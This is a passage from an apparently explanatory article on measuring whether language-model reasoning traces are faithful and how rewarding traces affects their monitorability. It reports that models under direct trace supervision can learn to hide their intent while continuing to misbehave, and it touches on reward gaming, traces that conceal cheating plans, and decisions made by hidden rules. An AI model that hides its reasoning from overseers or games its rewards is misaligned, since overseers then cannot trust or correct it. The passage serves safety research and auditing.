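On the prompts both covered, the single sentence scored 0.04 below the model's own 131 words, within the margin of error. The score depended on identifying the object. When the model could name it correctly, supplying just that name added 0.33, while a wrong name added 0.05.

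The result was similar for T2I-R1, which learned to write its reasoning through reinforcement learning. A 41-word sentence from another model did at least as well as T2I-R1's own 105 words of reasoning. T2I-R1 is instructed to include only what the prompt states, and Xu and colleagues point out that a faithful restatement can't identify an object the prompt never names.

These tests measure how useful a passage is once it is written, not whether writing it helped the model reach its answer. The model may have needed to reason at length to work out that the bird was a rooster, even if the image generator then needs only the words "a rooster". Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limit. When they asked the other model to identify the objects, it was right 49.3% of the time without reasoning and 53.5% after about 149 words of reasoning, a difference that could be due to chance. The result also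 may not carry over to a language model that writes both the reasoning and the answer, because in an image system the passage goes to a generator trained on captions.

### Change or remove single steps

A trace can matter as a whole and still contain many useless steps. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, score each step separately with what they call the True-Thinking Score (TTS). They make small random changes to the numbers in a step, force the model to answer at once, and record how much the probability of its original answer changes. They do this first with the earlier steps intact and then with the numbers in those steps changed too:

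$$\mathrm{TTS}(s)=\tfrac12\Big(\big|p(y\mid C,s)-p(y\mid C,s')\big|+\big|p(y\mid C',s)-p(y\mid C',s')\big|\Big)$$

Here $s$ is the step, $C$ is the text before it, $s'$ and $C'$ are the altered versions, and $y$ is the answer the model gives after its full trace. The model always sees the question. The first difference measures whether the step is necessary for the answer when the earlier steps are sound. The second measures whether the step can lead the model to the answer when the earlier steps are unreliable. Zhao and colleagues take absolute values because a harmful step also influences the answer.

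Three steps from a trace for the train problem, with made-up probabilities, might score like this:

| Step | Difference with earlier steps intact | Difference with earlier steps altered | TTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| So the journey takes an hour and a quarter. | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 14:05 plus 15 minutes is 14:20. | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| The train arrives at 14:20. | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

The first step repeats an earlier conversion and scores close to zero. The last step also adds nothing, but it scores nearly as high as the calculation because changing its time to 14:23 makes it contradict what it had repeated. An audit for restatement should therefore test deleting each step as well as altering it. If deleting "The train arrives at 14:20" leaves the probability at 0.98, the sentence was redundant.

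Deleting steps one at a time can make useful steps look useless. If two steps contain the same information, removing either one changes nothing, even though the model needs one of them. Removing steps in groups would reveal this. Removing a check that confirms a correct answer also changes nothing, so it makes sense to include traces in which an early step is wrong.

On MATH, TTS was 0.005 or less for nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% of those by Kimi-K2.6 and about 30% of those by Nemotron3-Super-120B. Zhao and colleagues call these steps decorative. They occurred throughout the traces, and most were intermediate calculations, which look like text a developer would want to reward. Some were self-checks. In one example, a correct self-check followed an altered calculation, but the model still gave the wrong answer.

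Experiments that removed steps from the traces support the score. With Nemotron3-Super-120B, deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the accuracy, but deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. Zhao and colleagues also trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 of its own traces with the lowest-scoring half of the steps removed. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, while its traces shrank from 732 tokens to 488. They describe this as a 66% reduction, but by these figures it is 33%, and 66% is close to the share that remained.

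Like CIR, TTS measures only whether the model uses the text, so a step that scores as decorative can still help a reader. Zhao and colleagues suggest TTS as a possible reward for reinforcement learning, but a developer who used it that way would need a different score for the audit.

### Edit the conclusion of the trace

Some models reason again after the trace, in the explanation they give with their answer. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the answer follows the trace by changing the conclusion at the end of the trace and checking whether the answer changes with it. Some edits only assert a different option, while others give a plausible argument for it. The model then either answers immediately or writes an explanation first.

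Averaged over these conditions, three models of the same size followed the edited conclusion this often:

| Model | Training | Graduate-level science | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-32B | Imitation of DeepSeek-R1's traces | 40.8% | 81.8% |
| OR1 | Imitation as for R1-32B, then RLVR | 29.9% | 49.6% |
| QwQ | RLVR | 19.5% | 13.4% |

The comparison between R1-32B and OR1 is the most useful, because OR1 is R1-32B with reinforcement learning added. OR1's answers depended less on the conclusion of the trace than R1-32B's did, which is a reason for caution about monitoring traces alone. Writing an explanation also changed R1-32B's answer in about a third of the science cases.

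A model can be right to ignore an edit. If its reasoning leads to B, it should not readily accept a final line that declares C without a reason. On the science questions, R1-32B followed 43% of the argued conclusions but only 17% of the bare assertions when it could write an explanation. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring the conclusion can improve accuracy, but they wanted to measure whether the trace predicts the answer.

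In a related experiment, researchers inserted altered restatements of the answer options near the start, in the middle or near the end of reasoning traces. Some of these shifted each option's label by one. A model passed if it noticed the error and kept its conclusion, or accepted the new labels and changed its conclusion to match. With shifted labels, R1-32B passed on an average of 46% of science questions across the three positions when the restatement looked like an ordinary step, and 63% when it looked like a revision. A restatement can therefore affect what a model does next, even when it gives a reader no new information.

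### Read a sample by hand

Automated tests can miss anything their designers didn't expect, so someone should also read the traces. The sample should include random traces, the traces with the highest rewards, and those on which the rewarded and held-out measures disagree most. Mixing traces from before and after training, and hiding which are which, keeps readers' hopes for improvement from biasing their judgments. Readers can mark each sentence as a new step, a check, or a repetition of the question, the answer or an earlier step.

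The random part needn't be very large. If a trick occurs in 5% of traces, 50 random traces have a 92% chance of containing at least one example, and 20 have a 64% chance.

Reading a model's reasoning can reveal faults that an accuracy score doesn't show. In Sullivan and Koller's samples, a Gemma model writes "Chicken sausages are 38" twice in a row before solving the problem correctly. A Llama model also reaches the right answer, but only after writing that "the total cost of the dog is $100", which would mislead a reader because $100 is the price of grooming.

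Human readers can also correct an automated judge. On 40 prompts, Xu and colleagues' judge scored images made from the benchmark's short description 0.38 points higher than images made from the model's own reasoning. Two human annotators found a difference of only 0.03 on the same prompts, so the researchers claimed that the two sets of images were equal. But human labels are noisy too. Four annotators agreed only moderately on another set of images, so an audit should have at least two people label each trace and report how often they agree.

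### Vestigial reasoning

Traces can fail these tests even if the model never gamed a reward. They may contain vestigial reasoning, which is useless text that persists because it appeared in outputs that were rewarded earlier in training.

Suppose a model early in training needs to write out its working to solve word problems about trains. Traces with working earn more reward, so the model learns to write them. Later it learns to produce the arrival time in one step. The working no longer contributes to the answer, but it still appears in correct responses, and GRPO reinforces every token in a correct response. Under a plain outcome reward, a trace without the working would score no higher, so training does little to remove the working.

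Researchers found a model whose trace apparently didn't help it decide. The model had learned to approve or reject loan applications by a hidden rule, and when they made it decide without writing a trace, it was still right most of the time. It is uncertain how common such traces are. One argument against their being common is that training usually removes text that doesn't help, and that the clearest examples come from models in unfamiliar situations or from training that also rewarded the trace.

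Earlier checkpoints can help distinguish vestigial reasoning from a gamed measure. If swapping the trace changed the answer early in training but not later, while the text stayed much the same, the model has probably learned to answer without the trace. If the useless text appeared only after the developer added a trace reward, that reward is more likely the cause.

A length penalty would probably remove vestigial text, but on the loan task it might remove the entire trace. Vestigial text could still give an overseer some hint of how the model once approached the task, though an unreliable one.

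### The case against rewarding traces

Some researchers think developers should avoid rewarding reasoning traces, because a trace is most useful to an overseer when nobody has trained the model to make it look good.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by about 40 researchers from AI companies, universities and institutes, argues that an outcome reward shapes the trace only through the trace's effect on the answer. The trace can therefore contain things the model has learned not to show in its final output, such as a plan to cheat on a test. Rewarding valid steps, brevity or a certain style puts direct pressure on the trace and might make it a less faithful record of how the model reached its decision. OpenAI reported in 2025 that if developers apply strong supervision directly to the trace, models can learn to hide their intent while continuing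 to misbehave.

This concern applies to several of the rewards for reducing restatement. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, lists length penalties and accidental or indirect pressure on reasoning traces among the reasons to expect monitorability to decline.

Accidental pressure on reasoning traces has already occurred. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes how the language models grading some recent OpenAI models' responses could also read the traces. OpenAI investigated and became less concerned about these incidents, and Redwood Research mostly agreed with its analysis. OpenAI still expects that enough pressure of this kind would reduce monitorability, and it stated in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see the trace. To follow this policy, a developer has to remove the trace from everything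 a grader reads, even when the grader is supposed to judge only the answer.

### The case for limited shaping

Leaving the trace out of the reward doesn't guarantee that it stays readable. Sullivan and Koller prove that an outcome reward doesn't limit how far a model's language can drift from human language, whereas imitating a fixed set of examples does. The proof shows only that unlimited drift is possible. Outcome rewards can also produce traces with almost nothing to monitor. Yu and colleagues' sudoku traces, for example, only restated the rules.

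A second proof in the same paper shows that any limit on language drift also limits the highest reward a model can reach. This doesn't show that shaping traces to be readable must reduce accuracy, because Sullivan and Koller's definition of drift covers answers as well as traces. A model that wrote ordinary English and always gave the right answer would have infinite drift, because it would never give the wrong answers that people sometimes give. DeepSeek's language reward slightly reduced performance, which is more direct evidence of a tradeoff.

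Korbak and colleagues also think that rewards on the reasoning could lead models to reason more safely and could help with tasks whose results are hard to evaluate. They say a developer might reasonably accept such a reward if it greatly improved a model's behaviour and reduced monitorability only slightly. They warn that a firm commitment to protect traces in their current form could rule out useful safety methods.

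### Aligned, orthogonal and in-conflict rewards

Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*, offer a way to judge a trace reward before training. They divide the total reward into a part for the output and a part for the trace, and compare what the two encourage:

- The rewards are aligned if the reasoning that helps the model earn the output reward also earns the trace reward.
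- They are orthogonal if the model can satisfy the trace reward without affecting its output reward.
- They are in conflict if the reasoning the model needs for a high output reward lowers its trace reward.

Kaufmann and colleagues predict that aligned rewards improve monitorability, orthogonal ones leave it about the same, and conflicting ones reduce it. They trained language models on tasks they had classified in advance and found that conflicting rewards did reduce monitorability. The prediction about aligned rewards remains untested, and it matters most to a developer who wants to reward informative reasoning.

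The next table applies the scheme to the main rewards for traces. These classifications are reasoning from how each reward works, not experimental evidence:

| Reward | Likely class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Probability gain, short answers | Aligned | Steps that make the correct answer more likely also help the model give it. |
| Probability gain, long answers | Uncertain | The reward can shrink the trace to almost nothing, which leaves little to monitor. |
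| Answering with the question hidden | Aligned | The model can answer reliably only if the trace contains what it needs. |
| CIR or SR | Aligned on hard questions, orthogonal on easy ones | On easy questions, the model can answer correctly whatever the trace contains. |
| Copying relevant passages and avoiding distracting ones | Aligned | The answer depends on the relevant facts. |
| Edit distance from the answer | Orthogonal, but in conflict for drafts | Rewording rarely affects an answer, but a writing or coding task may need a draft close to the final version. |
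| Repetition penalty | Orthogonal, but sometimes in conflict | Loops don't help, but repeating the question sometimes does. |
| Length penalty or rollout editing | Orthogonal on easy questions, in conflict on hard ones | A hard question may need long working or a late check. |
| Step correctness | Mostly aligned | Correct steps usually help, but a failed attempt can also lead to the right approach. |
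| Agreement between trace and answer | Orthogonal | A wrong answer can agree with its trace as well as a right one. |
| Rewarding a teacher that sees the solution | Outside the scheme | The explanation is itself the output. |

A reward's class often depends on the task and the model. CIR may be aligned with the outcome reward at the start of training but orthogonal by the end, once the model can answer without its written reasoning. In the same run, a length penalty may be harmless on school arithmetic but conflict with the outcome reward on competition problems. The developer should therefore classify each reward separately for each kind of task, and do so again as the model improves.

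An aligned reward can still be easy to game. For example, hiding the question makes the trace necessary, but a trace that only states the answer gets the same reward as one that derives it. The scheme predicts whether a model has an incentive to leave useful reasoning out of its trace, but the audit is still needed to check whether the model has filled the trace with something else.
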